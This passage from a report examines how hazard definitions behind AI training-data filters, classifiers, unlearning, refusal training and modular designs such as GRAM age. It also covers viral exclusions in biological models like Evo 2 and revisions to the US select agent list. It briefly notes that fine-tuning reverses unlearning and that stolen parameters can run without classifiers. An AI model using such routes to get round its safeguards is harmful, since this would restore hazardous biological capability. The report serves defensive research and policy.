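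Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. Anthropic's published experiment fits either side's description, since a loss of three percentage points is small but is also a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Another participant claimed, without giving a source, that Anthropic had filtered some of the data for Claude Opus 4 to try to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter protections, and that the results were inconclusive.

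Much of this dispute is unrelated to the age of the hazard definition. A filter that removes too much biology does so from the first day, and people will try to jailbreak a model however recent its definition is. The arguments about updating and tools do depend on age. When a model looks up a paper published after its training, the data filter has no effect, but a classifier can still scan the text as it enters the conversation. Whether the classifier blocks the text depends on its own hazard definition, which is only as current as its last revision. An outdated classifier would miss the same new hazards as an equally outdated filter, but the developer could correct the classifier without training a new model.

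The two sides have moved closer on this, as O'Brien (2026) now worries that the Deep Ignorance paper was too optimistic about filtering. Unlike Wei, he wants developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, since they cannot rely on a classifier as a backup.

A company that hosts its models can use a data filter and a classifier together. It can write one set of criteria for both, since Anthropic's chosen filter was a constitutional classifier. The company could then apply a revision to the deployed classifier within weeks and to the filter at the next training run. Until that run, the classifier would cover hazards the old filter missed, unless someone stole the parameters and ran the model without the classifier.

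### Applying a new definition to an existing model

Suppose biologists find a new hazard in a subject that a released model already knows well. The developer has five main options. The times below are rough estimates for a developer that already has the new labels or criteria.

| Repair | What changes | Time | Main cost | Use in a new open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on refiltered data | What the model knows | Months | A full training run | Yes |
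| Unlearning | The parameters, to suppress chosen knowledge | Days to weeks | Damage to related knowledge | Weak, because fine-tuning reverses it |
| Refusal training | How the model responds | Days to weeks | Refusal of harmless questions | Weak, for the same reason |
| Input and output classifiers | A separate program around the model | Days to weeks | Extra computation and some wrong refusals | None, because users need not run them |
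| Vetted access | Who may use the model | Days, once vetting exists | Checks and delays for legitimate users | None |

None of these repairs reaches copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Retraining is the only option that produces a model that never learned the newly hazardous documents. It also takes by far the most computation, around 120 times as much as relabelling in the Deep Ignorance project, so a developer will normally wait for the next model.

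Unlearning makes targeted changes to a finished model's parameters. The developer needs examples of the knowledge to suppress and the knowledge to keep, so it still has to turn the new hazard definition into a set of labelled documents. *Mark, Don't Erase*, a July 2026 paper from NAVER AI Lab in South Korea, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. RMU, the best of the unlearning methods, cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 22.9%, a little below chance. Accuracy on a mix of harmless subjects fell from 79.7% to 72.7%.

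RMU looked less effective when the model had to write out its answers. The model got 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrong, but wrong answers can still contain useful details. The researchers used three language models to look for such details, and at least one found them in 13.8% of responses, compared with 45.0% before unlearning.

Unlearning is also easy to undo. Rathi and Radford note that current methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning by an attacker. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt and found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect. By contrast, O'Brien reports that the filtered Deep Ignorance models still scored well below the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The two experiments used different models and tests, but the gap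 between their results is large enough to suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge the model still has.

This matters less for a hosted model, as long as the company restricts what customers can fine-tune it on. Unlearning could then be a reasonable stopgap between a discovery and the next training run.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain questions but leaves its knowledge in place. The developer can prepare it quickly because it needs only example questions and refusals. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, a plain version cut the score on hazardous questions to 1.9%, but accuracy on harmless subjects fell to 47.9%, and the model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Commercial developers put far more work into refusals than went into this baseline, so their results should be better. Still, a hurried patch for a new hazard might perform more like the baseline and refuse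 virologists' ordinary questions.

A developer can test and replace a classifier without changing the model. If a new rule blocks too many harmless questions, the developer can withdraw it the same day. But Roland and colleagues point out that developers must retune both refusals and classifiers for every release. A company that neglects this work will lose some of the protection.

Roland and colleagues observe that vetted access usually applies to whole models and accounts. A user gets either all of the model's abilities or a weaker model across the board. A company that learns of a new hazard can quickly put the model behind its vetting process, but this would also lock out people who use the model for unrelated work. Vetting works better alongside a classifier that can restrict one subject at a time.

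These options also differ when a hazard becomes less serious. A developer can immediately delete a classifier rule or widen access, and the model will answer as before because it still has the knowledge. If the subject was filtered out of the training data, the developer would have to teach it to the model.

### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of removing it

*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes token inoculation, a method that keeps hazardous knowledge in the model and is meant to control when the model uses it. The researchers further train a finished model on scientific papers, placing a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it on questions about the hazardous subject so that it learns to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company never supplies the marker in public use, so the model should refuse.

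The idea is that a model can refuse more precisely if it has knowledge of the hazardous material. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score on hazardous questions fell to 17.9% and the score on harmless subjects was 74.2%, better than with either RMU or plain refusal training. The model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, about a third as many as with plain refusal training. When it had to write out answers, it refused 87.9% of hazardous questions but also 30.1% of virology questions, which would still frustrate virologists.

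The researchers also varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If this holds for larger models, it is a reason not to filter training data for hosted models, because a filtered model may have trouble telling a dangerous question from one that only resembles it.

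The marks are nevertheless fixed at training time. To choose which sentences to mark, the researchers built a scale from two sets of keywords and scored each sentence by how closely it resembled the more hazardous set. They marked the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold. The keywords can go out of date, like those of any filter. The sentences and test questions both come from WMDP, which Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues also relied on, so a hazard missing from WMDP in March 2024 could escape all three teams.

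The researchers acknowledge that they cannot adjust the marks for a particular deployment without marking and training again. But the extra training is small, using 15,000 documents, about 9,600 fine-tuning examples and eight H100 chips. A developer could return to the finished model, mark the sentences by a new definition and repeat this stage with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. This makes the definition much easier to replace than one built into a pretraining filter.

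A developer who redrew the boundary would have to search for a good threshold again and retest the model. On multiple-choice questions, the balance between safety and usefulness was best when 40.5% of sentences were marked, and it worsened when more or fewer were marked. For written answers, the best share was about 64.5%.

The method offers no protection once someone has the parameters, because the model still contains the hazardous knowledge. The researchers assume that the model is hosted and say that an open-weight release would need further defences.

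### Separating knowledge into modules

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic on a design that stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Before training, they add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. They also label the training data by subject.

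When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general parameters and its virology module to predict the text. The module always learns from the paper, but the general parameters learn from it only some of the time, so virology knowledge collects mainly in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions, because each module can be kept or deleted separately.

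The team measured knowledge by a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on average for the special topics it kept, and models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On one of the removed topics, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65, so GRAM removed slightly more knowledge of that topic.

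The team then trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched filtering in the knowledge it kept, the knowledge it removed and its resistance to fine-tuning. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions in the comparison, while GRAM needed one.

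Removal continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and it became more effective with size relative to an unfiltered model. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects that were supposed to be removed. They also measured only how well the models predict text, which may not show how much practical help the models could give someone.

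GRAM's subject labels are fixed before training, as with a filter. If a new hazard appears in veterinary medicine, for example, and the model has no veterinary module, the developer has no module to delete for it. Roland and colleagues designed the method for cases where all the data is available during training, and they distinguish it from research on models that learn new subjects as they arrive.

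The developer can change who gets each module after training. Suppose it leaves a nuclear physics module switched on for everyone because the risk seems low. If a new result changes that judgement, the developer can switch the module off on its servers straight away. It does not need to have known in advance which papers would become dangerous, as long as most of them were about nuclear physics. A subject label is likely to stay accurate longer than a "hazardous" label, because a virology paper is still about virology whatever scientists later discover about its risks.

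This suggests making modules for subjects that are harmless now but might become hazardous. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of special topics in the story experiment from 4 to 20, removal became slightly less effective, but the model still kept and dropped topics as intended. Each module lets the developer restrict a subject later, but the developer has to build it before knowing whether it will be useful. Switching off a whole subject also deprives legitimate users of its harmless parts.

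Another experiment by Roland and colleagues is relevant to hazards that a definition misses, because they removed the labels from half the training data. With filtering, the model learned from the unlabelled text as if it were general text, while with GRAM, all the modules could learn from it. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. They think that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology.

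An out-of-date definition is a harder test because the missing labels are not a random half. The definition may miss every paper on a new technique. If the technique belongs to virology, the virology module might still absorb some of the knowledge because the text is similar. If it comes from a subject without a module, the knowledge has no obvious place to go except the general parameters. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors among the questions they want to study next.

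A developer could also delete the modules before publishing an open-weight model. This would be as permanent as filtering the training data, but the developer could decide what to delete using the science available on the day of release. A developer sets a filter's definition before training begins, so the later decision might reflect several more months of research.

GRAM is still a research project. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use it and that they may never do so. Researchers have not tested it on the largest models or determined how later stages of training affect the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary science for either a filter or a module to separate.

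### What prompts developers to revise

Being able to fix a definition quickly helps only if the developer notices that it needs fixing. Developers retune refusals and classifiers for each release, so each release is a good time to review the definition. But a company can retune a classifier for a new model without changing the classifier's criteria, so a recent classifier may still enforce an old definition.

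OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models, published in August 2025, are an example of reuse. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data with the filters it had made for GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so if OpenAI reused the filters unchanged, their hazard definition was at least 15 months old when it became permanent in the published models.

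Reusing a filter that works is sensible, and OpenAI may have updated it first. Outsiders cannot tell, because the gpt-oss model card is among the vague statements in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. A researcher told Fortune that AI companies keep such details private for competitive reasons and because of copyright worries. A company could avoid both problems by publishing only the date it last reviewed its criteria.

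When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which includes measures to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described this as a precaution prompted by its models' improving performance on its evaluations. This resembles a triggered review with a test score as the trigger, but Anthropic was deciding how strongly to protect against known hazards, not what counts as a hazard. Test scores can show that a model has become more capable, but someone would have to update the test for it to reflect a new paper that makes an old technique easier to misuse.

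## Evo 2 and ESM: leaving viruses out of biological models

Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, so developers filtering the training data don't have to judge what each document could teach a reader. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so the hazard definition can be a rule about organisms, such as "leave out every virus that infects people". A program can apply that rule to millions of sequences without labelled examples. But the rule depends on what scientists know about each virus's hosts, and that knowledge changes over time.

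Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, built the open-weight model Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described it in a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life.

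Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Arc scientists have since used AI to design bacteriophages, according to The New York Times (2026).

Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's parameters, code and training data so that other scientists could inspect and build on them. After the release of the first Evo in 2024, experts had warned that people could misuse a fully open model. Brixi and colleagues worked with these experts to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data. The exclusion was meant to keep Evo 2 from spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. It is much broader than this aim, since most viruses of plants and insects are no danger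 to people, but it would already cover an animal virus that scientists later find can infect people.

The exclusion seems to have worked. Evo 2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each letter, was high on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses. Brixi and colleagues also collected 18 datasets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect people, and Evo 2's scores did not correlate with the measurements. When testers tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

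However, there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare these results with, so nobody knows how well the model would have done without the exclusion, as Maiwald and colleagues point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Some of the weakness may come from the difficulty of modelling viruses.

The exclusion also has a drawback for medicine. One of the 18 datasets covers an adeno-associated virus, a type that doctors use to deliver gene therapies and that is not known to cause disease. A rule based on hosts excludes it because it infects people, whether or not it harms them.

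The developers of ESM3, a protein model described in *Science* in 2025, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the open model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins. The largest version of ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, is closed.

### Why the date of the host database matters

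A developer can judge whether a virus infects eukaryotes only from what a database records on a given day. That record changes when the virus spreads to a new species or when someone finds it in a host that nobody had checked before.

*Evolution shapes and conserves genomic signatures in viruses* took its eukaryotic viruses from a 2018 edition of the official list of virus species and later had to add SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A filter that looked for species names from the 2018 list would have missed it. Several coronaviruses were already known to infect people, so a filter that excluded whole families would have caught the new virus once scientists had classified it as a coronavirus.

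The same researchers found hosts for 2,519 of their 2,768 viruses in Virus-Host DB, a public database. The other 249, or 9%, had no host on record, although they were in a collection of eukaryotic viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found similar gaps in a 2026 release of the database. Three hantaviruses that cause human disease had no record of a human host, so the team added them by hand. Excluding whole families would probably have caught these viruses anyway through better-documented relatives, but checking each species separately would not have.

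Viruses known only from environmental samples are harder to classify. In *IMG/VR v.2.0*, Paez-Espino, Roux and colleagues (2018) describe a database that had tripled in size since their 2016 report. Of its roughly 756,000 entries, 735,112 were fragments that software had identified in mixed samples of DNA. Only 8,389 were reference viruses that scientists had grown. For most of the fragments, researchers can at best predict the host.

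Such predictions depend on data from a particular time. *IPEV* describes a program that uses deep learning to tell viruses of eukaryotes from viruses of bacteria and archaea. Its developers took their best-documented examples from host records they downloaded on 31 October 2021. If someone used the program to filter training data in 2026, part of the hazard definition would date from 2021, even if all the sequences were new.

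A developer also has to decide what to do with a virus whose host is unknown. Keeping it in the training data assumes it is harmless until someone shows otherwise. The developers of the first Evo were more cautious. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that they removed "potential eukaryotic viruses" and sequences whose taxonomic classification was too vague. This protects against later discoveries about the removed viruses but also discards some harmless phages.

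Evo 2's developers reused the first Evo's full dataset, including its phages, and added newer bacterial genomes, along with eukaryotic genomes that they downloaded in May 2024. The decisions about which of the original viruses to keep therefore date from 2024 or earlier, though Evo 2 came out in 2025. *Nature* published the work about a year after the preprint, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, so those decisions were more than a year old by then.

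Because the training data is public, outsiders could compare it with a newer host database and see whether the same rule would now exclude more of it. They cannot do this with the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed and withheld. The comparison requires an accurate statement of the rule. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of biological models, describes Evo 2's exclusion as covering viruses that can infect human cells, which is much narrower than the rule in the preprint. A developer who followed the narrower version would have to revise the exclusion whenever an animal virus was found to infect people.

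### An experiment with narrow and broad exclusions

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and elsewhere, reported on how much the breadth of the rule matters. They trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3. The training data came from a 2021 edition of UniRef50, a public collection of about 50 million sequences, each representing a group of similar proteins.

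The team removed four sets of proteins, each of which contained all of the narrower ones:

| What the filter removed | Entries removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

For the first two sets, a single recorded host was enough to exclude a whole family. For example, the narrowest filter removed all of a family's proteins if the database listed one of its viruses as infecting people. The team applied a 2026 host database and a 2026 classification of organisms to the 2021 sequences, so the definition was about five years newer than the data.

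The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that were at least 30% identical to a viral one. These made up about 1.9 million of the 2.4 million entries it removed. Such proteins can exist because some viruses insert their genes into their hosts' genomes. A filter based only on the organism's name would treat these genes as the host's own.

The team trained a separate model for each filter at the four smaller sizes, but used only the two broadest filters at 3 billion parameters. They also trained an unfiltered model at every size, a comparison that Evo 2 lacks.

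In the first of their three tests, they hid one amino acid, a building block of proteins, and had the model predict it from the rest of the sequence. They scored the predictions in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If the model gives the correct amino acid a probability p, the loss is −ln p nats, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a probability of about 37%. Guessing evenly among the 20 standard amino acids gives each a probability of 5%, a loss of about 3 nats.

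At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats compared with the unfiltered model. The broadest filter raised it by 0.161 nats. As a change in the typical probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid, these are

1 − e^(−0.102) ≈ 10% and 1 − e^(−0.161) ≈ 15%.

The broadest filter therefore removed 42 times as many entries but had about 1.6 times the effect. Its effect on non-viral proteins was at most 0.006 nats in either direction at every model size.

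These are moderate effects. On a larger set of held-out viral proteins, the unfiltered model of this size had a loss of 2.19 nats, and the broadest filter added 0.147. The filter therefore removed a little under a fifth of the model's advantage over even guessing:

0.147 ÷ (3.00 − 2.19) ≈ 18%.

Removing all viruses from the training data affected larger models more, raising the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 nats at 3 billion. Increasing model size made unfiltered models much better at predicting viral proteins, but improved filtered models less.

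In the second test, models ranked mutations by their likely effect on a protein. The team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Removing all viruses from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 in models with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in models with 3 billion, but had no clear effect in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viruses improved only 36% as much on viral proteins as models trained with them, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

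The third test measured how well a simple program could use the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch each other when the protein is folded. Removing all viruses lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins.

### One virus family accounts for most of the effect

The averages hide large differences between viruses. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses had these effects on the five groups of test proteins, which do not overlap:

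| Test proteins | Number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Phages and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 |
| Other viruses that infect eukaryotes but not people | 1,472 | 0.027 |
| Human-infecting viruses outside the two groups below | 1,461 | 0.361 |
| Viruses on official control lists, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 |

The third group accounts for about 82% of the total effect. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, made up 926 of the group's 1,461 proteins, and the unfiltered models predicted this family best. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that removing all viruses worsened the largest model's predictions about mutations.

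The average therefore does not measure the protection a filter gives against a typical dangerous virus. For most of the others, the filter removed little because the unfiltered model had learned little. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins for a protein model, so filtering might remove more ability from a better model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once because of the expense, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also tested only one architecture and trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect on viral proteins was still growing when they stopped, so they expect longer training would have increased it.

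None of the three tests measures the ability to cause harm. A model may become worse at predicting amino acids without becoming much less useful to someone who wants to cause harm, and nobody has worked out how to convert nats into risk. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026), a set of tests for models trained on DNA and RNA, found that a model can assign a high probability to a generated sequence that isn't biologically functional. This is another reason to treat prediction scores as rough proxies.

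### Why an old exclusion does not protect against a new hazard

The most important result for keeping definitions current is which viral families the models got worse on. Maiwald and colleagues tested the 650-million-parameter models trained without the human-infecting or eukaryote-infecting families, comparing their performance on the removed families with their performance on the families that stayed in the training data.

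Loss rose mostly in the removed families. It also seemed to rise in some other families, but the largest changes among these were in families with few test proteins, where an average is unreliable. The comparison excluded viruses with no assigned family.

The experiment suggests that developers cannot count on a filter that removes the viruses known to be dangerous in 2026 to also weaken a model on those discovered to be dangerous in 2030. The model will probably perform about as well on a retained family as if its training data had never been filtered, and it will keep that ability after the family is reclassified.

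The same result means that a developer can exclude one family without doing much damage to legitimate research on the others. It also suggests that models do not easily make up for missing data by learning from other viruses. Dong similarly found that DNA and RNA models performed worse on viruses that were distant from their training data in evolution or in time. The variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters.

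A virus discovered after training is therefore a different problem from a reclassified one. If nobody had sequenced the new virus's family, even an unfiltered model will probably do poorly on it. If scientists had already published many sequences from that family and thought it harmless, a narrow filter would have left those sequences in the training data.

### A reclassified family under narrow and broad rules

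Suppose two developers publish open-weight protein models at the end of 2026. The first developer excludes virus families with a recorded human host, and the second excludes families that infect any eukaryote. Before filtering, the training data contains 500 proteins from an imaginary virus family found only in bats.

The first developer keeps all 500 proteins because the database lists no human host. The second removes them because bats are eukaryotes. In 2028, doctors find one of these viruses in several patients, and the database then lists humans as a host. Neither developer has reworded its rule since 2026, but the first rule now excludes the whole family.

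The second developer has nothing to correct. The first developer can remove the 500 proteins from the next model's training data, but the 2026 model was already trained on them, and people who downloaded it can keep using it.

Other discoveries would affect the two rules differently, and a rule that excludes all viruses would cover more cases still:

| Later discovery | Excludes human-infecting families | Excludes eukaryote-infecting families | Excludes all viruses |
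|---|---|---|---|
| A new human virus in a family already known to infect people | Already excluded | Already excluded | Already excluded |
| A human virus in a family known only from animals | Missed | Already excluded | Already excluded |
| A human virus in a family with no recorded host | Missed | Missed | Already excluded |
| A hazardous gene in a bacterium | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third row assumes that the developer keeps viruses with unknown hosts. A cautious rule like the first Evo's could exclude that family too.

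The broader rule seems to gain little in practice. The closest evidence comes from the test group of viruses that infect eukaryotes but not people, since a reclassified animal virus would come from that group. At 650 million parameters, the average loss on this group was 0.038 nats higher with the broadest filter than with the narrowest, so the typical probability of the correct amino acid was about 4% lower. Part of this difference may come from removing the similar non-viral proteins.

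The gain from a broader filter would probably be larger in a better model. Maiwald and colleagues found that, at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the broadest filter tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered model handled well. Its advantage over a filter that removed only viruses also rose, from 0.036 nats in the smaller model to 0.086 in the larger one. A developer who chooses a narrow rule because breadth makes little difference today may regret it when the next model learns much more about animal viruses.

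Excluding a broader set of viruses reduces a model's general performance only slightly. Excluding eukaryote-infecting families removes 74,574 more entries than excluding only human-infecting families, about 0.15% of the data. But the loss affects almost entirely people who study those viruses. A plant scientist protecting a crop from a virus, or a vet developing an animal vaccine, would get a weaker model as a precaution against a discovery that may never be made. Excluding all viruses would also hurt researchers who want to treat bacterial infections with phages.

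For an open-weight model, the eukaryote rule still seems better than the human one, because a developer can later correct an exclusion that was too broad but not one that was too narrow. The case for a broad exclusion is weaker for a hosted model.

A broad rule can become outdated too. If scientists found that a supposed animal virus infected only bacteria, Evo 2's rule would no longer justify excluding it.

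### Revising a rule about organisms

A rule of this kind takes little work to review. The Deep Ignorance filter needed experts to judge scientific papers, whereas the maintainers of a host database update its records for everyone. A developer can compare two releases and list the families whose recorded hosts have changed. Each change could trigger a review, which would take a virologist a few hours if the list is short. If developers published the release numbers of the databases they used, as Maiwald and colleagues did, others could make the same comparison.

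An automatic comparison will not catch omissions in the database itself. In 2026 the database listed no human host for the three hantaviruses, even though they were known to cause disease, so waiting for a new release would not have been enough. Someone who knows the viruses still has to look for gaps.

Applying the revised rule to a large model means retraining it, which takes a lot of compute. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, about 70 times as many as one Deep Ignorance model. Evo 2's developers are unlikely to retrain it for a single virus family. The developer of a small protein model could retrain much more often.

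Even an up-to-date exclusion offers limited protection once a model is published. Maiwald and colleagues found that the lost performance can be restored at modest cost, and they conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that gives them dual-use abilities. They are more optimistic about controlling data because they found that each viral family's data mattered mostly for that family. One proposal for such control would sort new data into tiers, partly by viral family.

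A developer could also choose a much narrower exclusion, limited to pathogens already on government control lists. Maiwald and colleagues used the Australia Group's export-control list and US government lists to choose test proteins, but did not train a model with this exclusion. Matching the lists to the scientific classification took some manual work because the software could not find nine of the listed organisms and matched one entry wrongly. A filter based on these lists would also change only when governments changed the lists.

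## Select agents and chemical weapons schedules: official lists with review procedures

A developer who bases a filter on a government list needs to know how often the list changes. Two official lists have long enough records to show this. The US select agent list covers dangerous microbes and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. DNA suppliers also use lists like this one to screen orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, lists chemicals in three schedules. US law requires a review of the select agent list at least every two years, but the treaty sets no interval for changing its schedules.

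### How an agent gets on or off the US list

Congress ordered the current select agent list in a 2002 law, after the 2001 anthrax mailings killed five people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists threats to people, mostly through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists threats to animals and plants. The two departments share responsibility for "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals.

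HHS sets out its criteria for listing select agents in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024). It must consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. HHS may add other criteria, and in practice it also considers immunity in the population and how easily someone could produce the agent or alter its genes. Most of these facts can change even if the microbe does not. A new vaccine is a reason to remove an agent from the list, and a technique that makes the agent easier to produce is a reason to add it or keep it listed.

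USDA uses similar criteria, described in the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). Since 2018 it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would seriously harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. USDA can weigh this trade-off separately for each agent, whereas a data filter applies one threshold to every subject.

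In an ordinary revision, the agencies ask the public what to add or remove, and committees of government specialists review the answers. The agencies then publish a proposal, take comments again and send the final text to the White House budget office. In the latest round, the final rules took effect 30 days after publication.

### A two-year review that takes about five years

The agencies published final rules from these reviews in October 2008, October 2012, January 2017 and December 2024, following the rules of March 2005 that made the original list permanent. The public calls for comments that opened the last three rounds came in July 2010, as Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (2010) reported, in February 2015 and in March 2020. Counted in calendar months, the intervals are:

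| Call for comments | Final rule | From call to rule | Since the previous final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | October 2012 | 27 months | 48 months |
| February 2015 | January 2017 | 23 months | 51 months |
| March 2020 | December 2024 | 57 months | 95 months |

The gap before the October 2008 rule was 43 months, so the four gaps total 237 months and average about 59, almost two and a half times the interval in the law. By the R/2 formula, the average delay between a discovery and the next final rule would be about 30 months instead of 12.

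The agencies don't think they are breaking the law. USDA wrote that it had started the latest review within two years of completing the one before, so it seems to count the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next. On that reading, a review can take any length of time. If the previous review ended with the January 2017 rule, USDA must have begun work by January 2019, more than a year before it asked for public comment. The next review would only have to begin by December 2026.

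The latest revision of the select agent list took 58 months from the call for comments until it took effect, and very little of that was scientific review. HHS's advisory committee held seven meetings between June and December 2020. Almost 38 months then passed before HHS published its proposal on 30 January 2024. The pandemic probably explains some of this, since the call for comments came out on 17 March 2020. The agencies had also expanded the proposal with new rules on laboratory waste, reporting and inspections.

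USDA reported that commenters largely supported the changes to the list but raised legal, operational and policy concerns about many of the other proposed changes. Both agencies then split their proposals and finished the list first, which HHS said would avoid unnecessary delay. The list might have changed years earlier if they had separated the two in 2020. The White House review was quick by comparison. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CDC Final Rule on Select Agents and Toxins Update* (2024), HHS sent the rule on 3 October 2024 and the budget office announced its approval on 6 December.

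### An addition that took effect the same day

Additions can be slow too. The SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003, but CDC did not list it until it revised the list in October 2012. In *Cranking Up Biosecurity*, Akst reported that decision and the listing of two recently discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses.

In 2021 HHS used a faster procedure for laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. The rule came into force on 17 November 2021, the day HHS published it (Federal Register, 2021). Laboratories that already held such a virus had until 17 December to report it and until 15 February 2022 to register. Anyone who wanted to make one needed CDC's approval first (Federal Select Agent Program, *What's New*, 2021).

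The comment period ran until 18 January 2022 and drew three comments. By May 2022, no laboratory had asked to register one of these viruses, according to slides from the Federal Select Agent Program (2022), which CDC and USDA run together. Ballotpedia's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins rule (2023)* reports that HHS adopted the interim rule as final, unchanged, in March 2023. Finalizing the rule took more than 15 months, but the restriction was in force throughout.

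This was an easy case, because the rule seems to have affected hardly anyone. HHS restricted the hybrids 22 months after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. That was still early, since perhaps no registered laboratory held such a virus. HHS did not have to wait for a named strain because it defined the agent by how someone would make it.

US agencies can skip the first round of public comments when waiting would harm the public. They can make that case much more easily for a new danger than for an old one that has faded, so the faster process is mostly useful for adding items to a list.

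### How five agents came off the list

The changes that took effect on 16 January 2025 removed five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch. The other two were African horse sickness virus and an organism that causes a disease of maize and other crops.

HHS removed the *Brucella* species because few patients die, people rarely infect each other and antibiotics work. USDA added that modern farming limits the spread between farms and that there is an effective cattle vaccine. USDA removed the horse virus mainly because it depends on insects to spread and other countries have vaccines. It removed the crop disease because the disease needs particular conditions to become infectious.

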